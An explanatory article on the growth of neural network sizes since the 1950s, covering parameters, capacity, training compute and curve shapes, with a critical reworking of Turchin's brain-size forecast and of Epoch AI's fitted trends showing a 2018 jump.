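# How fast neural networks have grown, and whether the growth follows a nonlinear trend

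## What is counted as size, and what "nonlinear" growth means

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small connected units that loosely imitate the nerve cells of a brain. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its errors, and adjusts the numbers inside it until the errors shrink. Nobody writes out the rules by which the network recognises a face or continues a sentence. The earliest networks, in the 1950s, had around ten adjustable numbers, and the largest today have more than a trillion.

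Around 2018, some writers called this growth nonlinear and extrapolated the curve to the size of the human brain. Others saw steady growth followed by a jump, and still others doubted that anyone could keep paying for the growth. The disagreement is partly about which networks to count, and it arises partly because "size" and "nonlinear" are used loosely.

### Neurons and parameters

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, which Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) compares to knobs that training turns. Most of them are weights, one for each connection between two units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, then adds up the products and its own bias, which is another parameter. Its output depends on that sum.

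A network with two inputs, a middle layer of two neurons and one output neuron has nine parameters, because each of the three neurons has two weights and a bias. In this example, each input is 0 or 1, and a neuron outputs 1 when its weighted inputs plus its bias exceed zero, and 0 otherwise. If all four middle weights are 1 and the two middle biases are −0.5 and −1.5, the first middle neuron outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and the second does so only when both are. If the output neuron has weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, it outputs 1 exactly when the inputs differ, a function called "exclusive or". With different parameter values, the same wiring can compute a different function.

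"Model size" nearly always means the number of parameters, not the number of neurons. A network with three neurons can have nine parameters, and the gap widens quickly as networks grow. A layer of 1,000 neurons that takes its input from 1,000 others has 1,000 × 1,001 parameters, about a million, because each neuron has 1,000 weights and one bias. Doubling the width of both layers doubles the number of neurons and roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

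A language model's parameters can be counted with or without its embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each word or word fragment. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, left the embeddings out because this gave them cleaner scaling laws (fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as it grows). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the best-known later study, nicknamed Chinchilla, counted all parameters. The choice matters mainly for small models. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with 12 layers of width 768 has 85 million parameters without embeddings and 124 million with them. In a transformer with 48 layers of width 1,600, embeddings are only about 5% of the total.

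### Capacity

People care about parameter counts mostly as a stand-in for capacity, which is how much a network can represent or store.

A single neuron with two inputs and a bias has three parameters. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, all except the exclusive or and its opposite. More generally, if n points have no special arrangement, the number of ways a neuron with k parameters can label them "yes" or "no" is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients (n − 1 choose l) for l from 0 to k − 1. For k = 3, this gives all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. For any k, the neuron can reproduce every labelling of k points and half the labellings of 2k points.

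Friedland and Krell (2018), in *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the same two thresholds hold for whole networks as upper limits. Their "lossless memory dimension" is the largest number of randomly placed points for which a network can reproduce every labelling, and they put it at the number of weights, including biases. Their "MacKay dimension", the number of points at which the network can still reproduce half the labellings, is twice that. A yes-or-no label is one bit, so on this account a parameter stores at most one bit without loss, however many digits the computer uses to represent it. They then trained small networks, with up to four inputs and eight middle neurons, on random points. Measured capacity stayed below the limits and rose about linearly with network size, and extra layers brought no more than a linear gain. The experiment supports the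 linear rule but doesn't settle whether it holds for networks of practical size, because the networks were very small and the possible labellings could only be sampled for the larger ones.

*The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) uses a different measure, capacity, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct functions that an architecture can compute as its weights vary. The single neuron above can compute 14 functions, so its capacity is log2(14), or about 3.8 bits. The nine-parameter network can compute all 16, so its capacity is 4 bits. It has three times as many parameters as the neuron but only 5% more capacity. This is an extreme case, because two binary inputs allow no more than 16 functions.

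For larger networks of simple threshold neurons, in which each layer connects fully to the next, Baldi and Vershynin proved a general formula, correct up to a constant factor. For each pair of neighbouring layers, multiply the number of connections between them by the width of the narrowest layer so far, counting the inputs as a layer. Then add up the results. Two things follow:

- Doubling every layer's width multiplies the weights by four and the capacity by eight.
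- A narrow layer acts as a bottleneck for everything after it. Three layers of 1,000 have 2 million weights and a capacity of the order of 2 billion bits. Layers of 1,000, 10 and 199,000 also have 2 million weights, but the formula caps their capacity at about 30 million bits.

They also found that, other things being equal, shallow networks compute more functions than deep ones, although the functions deep networks compute are more regular.

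The two theories define capacity differently, so their figures are far apart. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, Baldi and Vershynin calculate a capacity of about a million bits, or roughly a thousand per weight, while Friedland and Krell calculate one bit per weight. The larger figure counts all the functions the neuron could compute over every possible input, whereas the smaller is the number of arbitrary labels it can always reproduce. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much a network remembers of its training data, and it can now be compared with measurements.

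Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on noise. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens (a token is a word or word fragment, here just an arbitrary symbol) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Because noise has no patterns, a model can predict it only by memorising it. The researchers measured how many bits the trained model's predictions saved in encoding the data, for increasingly large datasets. The models memorised small datasets completely, but past a certain dataset size the total number of bits memorised stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, or some 35,000 sequences.

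Across models from 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual designs between 2.9 and 3.9. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

Other methods give different constants. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of noise and found about 2 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the random-data method to two-layer transformers that had to remember only one label per example, and found 0.785. Morris and colleagues also cite work from the 1960s to the 1980s that put single-layer networks at up to 2 bits. The published figures therefore run from just under 1 to just under 4. This fivefold range matters when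 comparing two particular models, but it is small next to growth from ten parameters to a trillion, which is eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Parameter count is therefore a decent proxy for storage on a long historical chart, although storage is not the same as skill.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that training takes. For language models a short formula ties it to size:

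C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations, as Kaplan and colleagues did. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or 4, which brings the total to about 6 per parameter per token.

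*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take ten years on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The formula leaves out the attention operation, by which a transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another. The paper puts attention at typically less than 10% of the total compute for the models it covers.

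Compute depends on D as well as N, so it doesn't always rise with size. Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. That works out to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's compute, with less than a twentieth of its parameters. A chart of compute may therefore bend in different places from a chart of size.

The formula also needs adjusting for some recent models. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only those parameters in N. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the text it learns from, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) replaces the 6 with 8 or 10, depending on the set-up.

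### Four shapes of growth

The invented series below all start at 10 and reach 20 after one year.

| Size in year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 10 a year) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Exponential (×2 a year) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Faster than exponential (×2, ×3, ×4 and so on) | 10 | 20 | 60 | 240 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 50,400 |
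| Exponential with a break (×2, then ×5 from year 3) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 400 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

On an ordinary chart, the last three all look like a curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply. People therefore plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same height. The next table shows how much each series rises on that axis per year, in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

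| OOMs gained in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Faster than exponential | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Exponential with a break | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When size is plotted over time on a logarithmic axis, exponential growth forms a straight line. Linear growth flattens out, while faster-than-exponential growth curves upward throughout. A sudden change in the exponential growth rate produces two straight segments with different slopes.

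Exponential growth is already nonlinear, so calling the growth of neural networks nonlinear adds very little, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The more debatable claim is that growth is faster than exponential, so that the line bends upward on a logarithmic axis. That claim depends little on whether one plots parameters or capacity. If capacity rises as a fixed power of the parameter count, as Baldi and Vershynin's formula implies for networks that widen in proportion, a straight line for one is also a straight line for the other, with a different slope.

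The shape matters most to anyone who extrapolates. At year 6, the bending series is five times as large as the broken one. If both follow their own rules for ten more years, the broken series reaches 98 billion and the bending series reaches 3.6 quadrillion, about 36,000 times as much. The plain exponential series would reach 655,360 and the linear one 170.

### Slopes, doubling times and fitted lines

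Some authors state growth as a slope s in OOMs per year, others as a doubling time. To convert, note that a doubling is a climb of log10(2), or 0.301 OOMs. At s OOMs a year this takes 0.301 / s years, so

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / s

A slope of 0.1 gives a doubling time of 3.61 / 0.1, or 36 months, which is growth of about 26% a year. At that rate, growing tenfold takes ten years. A slope of 0.9 gives a doubling time of 4 months, which is growth of nearly a factor of eight each year, and growing tenfold takes about thirteen months.

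Because real networks don't fall exactly on a line, researchers estimate the trend with a log-linear fit. They take the logarithm of each model's size or compute and find the straight line over time with the smallest sum of squared errors. The line's slope is the growth rate. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line, and 0 means that the line fits no better than a flat line at the average. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) reports a slope, a doubling time and an R² for each of its fits to data from 121 well-known systems.

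When data span many orders of magnitude, a line can have a high R² and still miss individual points badly. Many companies keep their models' parameter counts secret, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to infer them from how many obscure facts each model gets right. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a straight line between the score and the logarithm of size has an R² of 0.910, but the size estimate for any one model has a 90% margin of about a factor of three in either direction.

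A high R² also doesn't show that the underlying trend is straight. A single line through the broken series above has an R² of 0.96, but its slope is 0.50 OOMs a year, a rate at which that series never grew. For the series that bends throughout, R² is 0.98. The residuals are more informative than R². In both cases, the points lie above the line at the two ends and below it in the middle, which is a sign that a straight line is the wrong shape. But a gradual bend and a sudden break produce much the same pattern, and with a few dozen scattered models it can be hard to tell which is present.

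## The view that growth was explosive by 2018 and heading for the size of the brain

Alexey Turchin, who studies existential risk at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, made the most detailed case that neural networks were quickly approaching the size of the brain. He wrote the paper, *Assessing the future plausibility of catastrophically dangerous AI*, in 2018 and published it in *Futures* in 2019. The journal's reviewers advised him to remove concrete dates because these might encourage states to pursue AI, so the dates below come from the 2018 manuscript.

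Turchin's argument from network size starts with Google's 2012 image network, known for recognising cats, which had a billion parameters. In 2016 Google had a network with 130 billion, which Turchin believed was the one behind Google Translate. He summarised this as 100-fold growth in five years. The adult human brain has 100 to 500 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and he treated a synapse as roughly equivalent to a parameter. If growth continued at the same speed, a network would reach the low estimate of 100 trillion around 2024.

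Turchin saw the same trend in the number of artificial neurons. IBM was building chips whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. By Turchin's figures, IBM's "artificial brain" grew from 256 neurons to 64 million in the six years to 2017, and the company projected ten billion by 2020. The growth to 2017 works out to 0.9 OOMs a year, or a doubling every four months. Turchin rounded this up to a factor of ten a year and estimated that the system could reach 100 billion neurons, about the human number, as early as 2021. This is weaker evidence than the Google series, because joining more chips together adds neurons whether or not those neurons have learned anything.

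Turchin wanted to find the earliest plausible date for "dangerous AI", rather than the most likely date for human-level AI. He defined dangerous AI as AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, whether or not it has general intelligence. He compared the problem to predicting a bridge's collapse, where people need to know how soon it might happen, and half of all collapses happen before the median date. He therefore proposed planning for the date when the probability reaches 5%. In the expert survey he used, the probability of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year. At that rate it reaches 5% after four years, although the survey's median date was 45 years away.

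That is a sensible rule for precaution, but it makes a forecast hard to refute, because a date with a 5% chance should pass without incident 19 times out of 20. The forecast of network size is easier to refute because it describes where a trend leads if it continues. Turchin also put the Google series in the column for median dates, with the year 2025, in the table that combines all his projections.

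### Reworking the arithmetic

A hundredfold increase in five years is 6.6 doublings, or one every 9 months. At that rate, going from 130 billion to 100 trillion takes another 9.6 doublings, or 7.2 years. Google's researchers published the larger network in January 2017, so the growth would reach 100 trillion in early 2024, as Turchin wrote.

But growth from 1 billion to 130 billion is 130-fold, and 2012 to 2016 is four years. With these figures, size doubles every 6.8 months and the remaining 9.6 doublings take five and a half years, which gives about 2022. An earlier forum comment that used the same figures also gave 2022. The rounding alone moves the date by about two years. Setting the target at 500 trillion synapses instead of 100 trillion adds 2.3 doublings, or 21 months at the slower rate.

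Both versions describe fast but plain exponential growth. Two points can't show anything more, because it takes at least three to detect a bend.

Elsewhere in the manuscript, Turchin based his argument for faster-than-exponential growth on hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity is proportional to 1 / (T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed date in the future. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the quantity becomes infinite at T. He can't have had such a curve in mind for network sizes. If Google's two networks lay on a hyperbolic curve, T − 2012 would be 130 times T − 2016, and networks would have become infinitely large 11 days after the 2016 point.

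His hyperbolas come from human history. One, published in 1960, extrapolated world population to infinity on 13 November 2026. Another, which he took from a writer named Panov, dates technological revolutions and makes each interval 2.67 times shorter than the last. Its final two dates, 1830 and 1950, are 120 years apart, so the next intervals are 45 years, 17 years, 6 years and so on. These add up to 72 years, so the series ends in late 2021. When Turchin replaced the rule's first two dates after 1950 with 1991 and 2012, the end moved to 2024.

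None of these series includes the size of a neural network, and Turchin acknowledged that population had stopped growing hyperbolically by the 1960s. The closest he came to a link was his observation that the doubling time for computing fell from four years in the early twentieth century to two years in the second half of the century, and then to one year in the age of neural networks. He also cited OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. These claims are about hardware and spending, and network sizes could still grow exponentially at a steady rate even if both were accelerating.

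### The network behind the 130 billion

The largest network in Google's paper, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), was a language model trained on Google News articles, not a translation network. It had 137 billion parameters, while the paper's translation networks had 8.7 billion. If Turchin had used the smaller figure, he would have found a doubling every 19 months and a date of 2038.

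Nearly all of the 137 billion parameters were in one layer, which contained 131,072 small networks called experts, each with about a million parameters. For each word, another small network, called the gate, scored the experts and selected only a handful to process it, leaving the rest unused. The layer then added up the selected experts' outputs, weighted by their scores.

Shazeer and colleagues built a series of such models and kept the computation per word at about 8 million multiplications, however many experts there were. Each word passed through about 8 million of the 137 billion parameters, or one in 17,000. (This leaves out the final step, in which the model assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary.) In an ordinary "dense" network, such as Google's 2012 network, each input uses every parameter. If we count only the parameters in use, Turchin's series falls from a billion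 to 8 million. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because the 2012 network processed a whole picture at a time and the later one a single word. But the hundredfold growth was clearly in the number of parameters stored, with no matching growth in the computation done for each input.

There is a good case for counting storage. Shazeer and colleagues added parameters to give their models more room for knowledge without increasing the computation per word, and this helped up to a point. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. After training on 100 billion words, a model with 68 billion parameters had a perplexity 39% below that of an ordinary network that used the same amount of computation. At 137 billion parameters, perplexity went back up, possibly because the model was too sparse.

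So the network on which Turchin based his forecast was a worse language model than one with 68 billion parameters, half its size. He had excluded some "very large simulations" from his trend because their results were unimpressive, and by that standard the smaller model would have been a better endpoint. Using it only moves the forecast date to 2025. Counting only dense networks would have produced a very different trend, because Google's dense translation system of 2016 had 278 million parameters, fewer than the image network of 2012.

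### What existed by 2024

The forecast held in the autumn of 2021. A doubling every 9 months implied a model of about 10 trillion parameters by then, and *M6-10T* (2021) describes one of that size. Its developers pretrained it in 10 days on 512 GPUs, the processors used for most AI training, and it predicted text better than their earlier baseline.

The model used little training compute for its size, however. Even if each GPU sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, ten days of training would come to 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, a seventh of what GPT-3 needed, although the model had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

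Recommender systems, which predict what a user will click on, had grown even faster. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) traces their growth from a Google model with 1 billion parameters in 2016 to a Facebook model with 12 trillion. Nearly all of a recommender's parameters are in its embedding table, which has a row for each user, video or advertisement instead of each word. To make a prediction, the system looks up the relevant rows and feeds them into a fairly small neural network. Lengthening the table takes more memory but hardly any more computation.

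Lian and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, then tested a recommender with 100 trillion parameters. Its neural network had just 12 million, and the rest were in the table. They filled the table by adding randomly generated IDs to a public dataset of advertising clicks. The table had about 780 billion rows of 128 numbers each, while the original dataset had 44 million records. If the enlarged dataset had the same number of records, each would have needed to use about 18,000 rows of its own for every row to be used once.

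With 100 trillion parameters, they measured the system's training speed but didn't test whether it made better recommendations. It processed about as many training examples per second as it did with far fewer parameters. The largest model they trained on real data, for Kuaishou's own videos, had 2 trillion parameters in its table and 34 million in its neural network.

The other system to pass 100 trillion parameters was BaGuaLu, which runs on a supercomputer with over 37 million processor cores. Ma, He and Qiu (2022) reported in *BAGUALU* that it could train models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. They also said it could train models with 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain.

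A system able to train such a model could still need years to finish. If every parameter were used for every token, training 174 trillion parameters on the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 saw would take 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about ten years at 10¹⁸ operations a second. A sparse model would need much less computation, but then its parameter count would again not be directly comparable with those of earlier dense networks.

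Language models stayed far smaller. The table compares the main candidates with the forecast of 100 trillion.

| System | Year | Total parameters | Shortfall | What it demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 185-fold | A fully trained dense language model |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 63-fold | A trained sparse language model |
| Kuaishou's video recommender | 2021 | 2 trillion | 50-fold | Training and testing on real user data |
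| *M6-10T* | 2021 | 10 trillion | 10-fold | Ten days of pretraining, better than a baseline |
| Facebook's recommender | 2021 | 12 trillion | 8-fold | The largest recommender reported at the time |
| Test by Lian and colleagues | 2021 | 100 trillion | None | Training speed with made-up IDs |
| BaGuaLu | 2022 | 174 trillion | None | Capability; speed reported for 14.5 trillion |

Computers could hold a network the size of the brain two or three years before Turchin's date, but his forecast was wrong for useful networks. Two systems reached that size, but he had excluded very large networks with unimpressive results, which rules out both. The closest of the others was eight to ten times too small. No published language model continued the trend past 2021, and the largest of the 93 models of known size in Li's 2026 collection has 1.6 trillion parameters. Some companies keep their models' sizes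 secret, so a larger one may well have existed by 2024, but it would have had to be about 60 times larger than the largest in that collection for the forecast to be right.

### Turchin's revision of 2021

Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, revised the argument while the trend still seemed to be holding. He admitted that some of his earliest predicted dates, in 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed. He wrote that the earliest time for dangerous AI was now nearer 2025 and, given the uncertainty, settled on "before 2030".

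He also called the 2012 image network an outlier, which removes one of the two data points behind the original forecast. He replaced it with networks from the leaderboard of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The largest had grown from 60 million parameters to 14 billion in eight years, and he concluded that image networks would reach 100 trillion in the mid-2030s. But the 14-billion-parameter network was another mixture-of-experts model. The next largest had 2.4 billion parameters, and using it instead moves the projected date to 2044. The first version's prediction of 100 trillion synapses around 2024 still appears a few lines later.

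Turchin kept the earlier date for language models. OpenAI's GPT series had grown from 110 million parameters in June 2018 to 175 billion with GPT-3 in May 2020, nearly two orders of magnitude a year. He regarded GPT-3 as an outlier too, and estimated one order of magnitude a year for language models in general. Growth at that rate from the 530 billion parameters of Megatron-Turing, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, again gives 100 trillion by early 2024. The forecast was already too high six months after that announcement, when the trend implied 1.7 trillion parameters and PaLM had 540 billion.

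The spread of possible answers is wide, even among the networks that Turchin discussed and their direct successors:

| Growth used | Doubling time | Year of 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 130 billion in four years | 6.8 months | 2022 |
| 100-fold in five years, as Turchin put it in 2018 | 9 months | 2024 |
| Language models, tenfold a year from 530 billion | 3.6 months | 2024 |
| Sparse language models, 137 billion (2017) to 1.6 trillion (2021) | 13.5 months | 2027 |
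| Image networks, 60 million to 14 billion in eight years | 12 months | 2034 |
| 1 billion to Google's 8.7-billion translation network in five years | 19 months | 2038 |
| Image networks, 60 million to 2.4 billion in eight years | 18 months | 2044 |

The row for sparse language models is probably the fairest comparison with the 2016 network, because those models have the same kind of design and task. It shows rapid growth, but at about two-thirds of the speed that Turchin's argument required.

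### Are parameters like synapses?

The forecast of when a network will reach 100 trillion parameters has little significance if that many parameters don't amount to a brain.

A synapse does resemble a weight. It passes on a signal more or less strongly, and learning changes its strength, much as training changes a weight. Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, accepted in a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with deep learning that the amount of chemical messenger a nerve cell releases, together with the number of receptors for it, acts as a weight.

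He objected that this describes only the first step. The signals then travel along dendrites, the branches where most synapses sit, and dendrites also process information. When the voltage in a branch gets high enough, the branch produces its own electrical spike, which amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches and can make the whole cell fire. Dettmers compared this to a step in convolutional networks (the classic design for image recognition) that keeps the strongest of several neighbouring signals. He argued that with dendritic spikes included, one neuron is about as complex as a convolutional network with two convolutional layers. Incoming signals also set off chains of protein reactions inside the cell and switch genes on and off, which changes how the cell responds later. On this view, the brain is more like 86 billion small networks than one network of 100 trillion parameters.

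It is unclear how much this should change the forecast, because nobody knows how much of the machinery in a cell contributes to thinking and how much only keeps the cell alive and working. Dettmers left proteins and genes out of his estimate of the brain's computing power because they were too complicated to model, and he treated the result as a lower bound. Even if a synapse were worth a thousand parameters, networks that kept doubling in size every 9 months would reach the size of the brain only seven and a half years later than if it were worth one. Dettmers drew a much stronger conclusion, that a technological singularity was unlikely this century, but it relied on assumptions about future computers as well as neurons.

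Even the number of synapses is uncertain. Dettmers estimated about 10 trillion for an adult, a tenth of Turchin's low estimate. By that count, *M6-10T* had already matched the brain in 2021. But Dettmers also wrote that a quarter of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebrum and have 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each. That makes at least 107 trillion synapses in the cerebrum alone, so his total looks too low and Turchin's range more plausible.

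Estimates of the brain's speed vary far more. Turchin quoted a range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, a larger factor than the growth of neural networks from ten parameters to a trillion. He chose 10¹⁶ as a cautious threshold for matching the brain. The supercomputer Summit had already passed it in 2018, although by another of his measures machines were still six years from matching the brain.

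Turchin's best reply to these objections is that the analogy needn't be exact, because larger networks kept performing better. Shazeer and colleagues provide good evidence of this. Their translation networks with 8.7 billion parameters beat Google's dense system with 278 million, while using only 40% as much computation per step. Extra size helped less when data were scarce. On a smaller collection of about 830 million words, the gains began to shrink once the expert layer had more than a billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws later described the general pattern. Lian and colleagues likewise wrote that every jump in the size of recommenders had significantly improved quality, though their own test at 100 trillion parameters couldn't confirm it.

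This reply supports the expectation that larger networks will be better, but it doesn't support treating 100 trillion as the finishing line. Turchin described performance as growing with the logarithm of network size. If so, each doubling improves performance by about the same amount, and the doubling that crosses 100 trillion is no more important than the one before it. His animal evidence has a similar weakness. He argued that ability in animals rises with the size of the cortex, but he also noted that a species of whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with 21 billion in humans.

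Image networks are further evidence of this. According to Turchin's figures, they matched the human error rate of about 5% on ImageNet in 2015. In 2021, the largest network on the leaderboard still had 7,000 times fewer parameters than his low estimate of the number of synapses in a brain.

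## The view that growth was steady until about 2018 and then jumped

*Deep Learning* (2016), a widely used textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, plotted the number of neurons in 20 networks, from the perceptron of 1958 to GoogLeNet, an image network of 2014, next to a scale of animals from the sponge to the human. According to the book, networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years since researchers introduced hidden units, the neurons in the middle layers. Unless new technology sped this up, networks would not have as many neurons as a human brain until at least the 2050s. Turchin, in the manuscript he wrote two years later, expected networks to match the brain some thirty years sooner.

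The chart's time axis runs to 2056. A trend that doubles every 2.4 years and reaches 86 billion neurons in that year would have been at about 600,000 in 2015, which fits the textbook's remark that networks were then still smaller than a frog's nervous system. That rate is about 33% a year, whereas Turchin, whose projection for IBM's chips also counted neurons, assumed tenfold growth.

The textbook's rate is hard to compare with rates for parameters. If every neuron keeps the same number of connections, parameters also double every 2.4 years, or 29 months. If the connections per neuron grow in proportion to the number of neurons, parameters quadruple in that time, doubling every 14 months. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville noted that the number of connections per neuron had been within a factor of ten of the number in mammalian brains for decades, which suggests a figure nearer to 29 months.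 But many of the networks on their chart were convolutional. Such networks reuse the same weights at many positions in a picture, so they have far fewer parameters than connections.

### Counting parameters instead of neurons

In Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón avoided the conversion by collecting the parameter counts of 139 systems built since 1952, most of them neural networks. Epoch AI, which Sevilla co-founded, is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They chose the systems for their citations, awards or historical importance, and admitted a bias towards systems they found interesting.

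They estimated the growth rates by eye. From 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months in every field they looked at. They saw no break in the trend in 2011 and 2012, when deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) began to beat other methods at recognising images. They took this as weak evidence that networks had been improving along the same path for years and overtook other methods around then without an algorithmic breakthrough. That inference seems shaky, because a better algorithm could get more out of networks of the same size, and a chart of parameter counts would not show it.

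Language models were the exception to the steady trend. Their growth sped up sharply between 2016 and 2018, to a doubling every 4 to 8 months by one of the article's estimates and every 3 to 5 months by another. Epoch AI did not settle on a cause. Researchers may have realised that larger models were worth the money, or new designs such as the transformer may have made better use of extra size.

### The fitted trends

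A year later, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, enlarged the collection to 238 notable models and fitted lines to it. A model qualified if it met at least one of four conditions:

- its paper had more than 1,000 citations
- it had widely accepted historical importance
- it improved on the best result in a relevant benchmark or task
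- it had an important practical use, for instance in a popular search engine or translation program.

They generally took only the largest model from each paper. If a paper didn't give the number of parameters, they could usually calculate it from the network's design, which is easier than estimating training compute.

They saw growth speed up in mid-2018 and fitted separate lines to the two periods. They then split the later models into those below 20 billion parameters and those above 70 billion, and fitted a line to each group.

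| Period and models | Number of models | OOMs a year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018, all | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion | 27 | 0 | No trend | 0.00 |

On the first two lines, growth rose from about 24% a year to about sevenfold a year. The second line has a low R² because notable models of the same year differed enormously in size. Its growth rate is still fairly well determined, with a doubling time of 3.5 to 4.3 months.

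The paper's abstract describes a larger jump, with language models growing by seven orders of magnitude from 1950 to 2018 and by another five from 2018 to 2022. But a trend line that rises 0.9 orders of magnitude a year gains only about three and a half in four years. The figure of five seems to come from comparing the trend in 2018, at about 30 million parameters, with the largest models of the later period, at 2 trillion. In an online summary, Villalobos and colleagues put the later increase at four orders of magnitude.

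### Language models account for most of the jump

Villalobos and colleagues sorted the models into language, vision, games and "other", a group that includes speech recognition, drawing and systems that combine text with images. Before 2018, models in all four groups grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. After that, language and "other" models grew fastest, even when models above 70 billion parameters were excluded. Vision models grew at a moderate pace, and the growth of game models slowed. From 1950 to 2022, vision models grew by seven orders of magnitude, which language models had already done by 2018.

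So the jump was largely in language models, and it is unclear why vision models had no similar jump. Epoch AI suggested that language models might gain more from extra size, or that vision models might be short of training data or need more compute for each parameter. The point about data has some support. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up AI*, the datasets used to train large language models have tripled in size every year since 2010, while training datasets in general doubled every nine to ten months, or about 2.4-fold a year, but this difference is fairly small compared with the one in model size.

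The date of the jump is also odd. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* found that training compute had sped up in the early 2010s, so for several years compute grew rapidly without a similar speed-up in model size. Villalobos and colleagues thought a shift in interest towards language might explain this, because large language models have many parameters for the compute they use.

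Game-playing systems, by contrast, use a lot of training compute for their size. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess and Go program, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, a 2012 image network, but took nearly 100,000 times as much compute to train. It learned by playing millions of games against itself and ran its network many times for each move. If the largest projects shift from games to language, model size can jump while compute keeps growing on the same trend.

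### One new trend or two?

The models released after 2018 seem to form two clusters, with few between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues thought the lower cluster might be the old trend at a faster pace, doubling every 8 months, and the upper one a separate group of very large models with no trend of its own. They preferred this reading to a single trend line, but warned that dividing a small sample by both date and size risked overfitting, or mistaking noise for a pattern.

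The two readings lead to different forecasts. If a single trend line fits all the models, a typical notable model becomes seven times larger each year. On the other reading, the lower cluster grows less than threefold a year and the top models aren't getting larger, so Villalobos and colleagues expected the rest of the field to catch up with the largest models within a few years.

One reason to treat the separate lines with caution is that the models are grouped by size, which is also what the lines measure. The lower group excludes models with more than 20 billion parameters, which pulls its later sizes down and flattens its line. The older trend could therefore have been faster than a doubling every 8 months.

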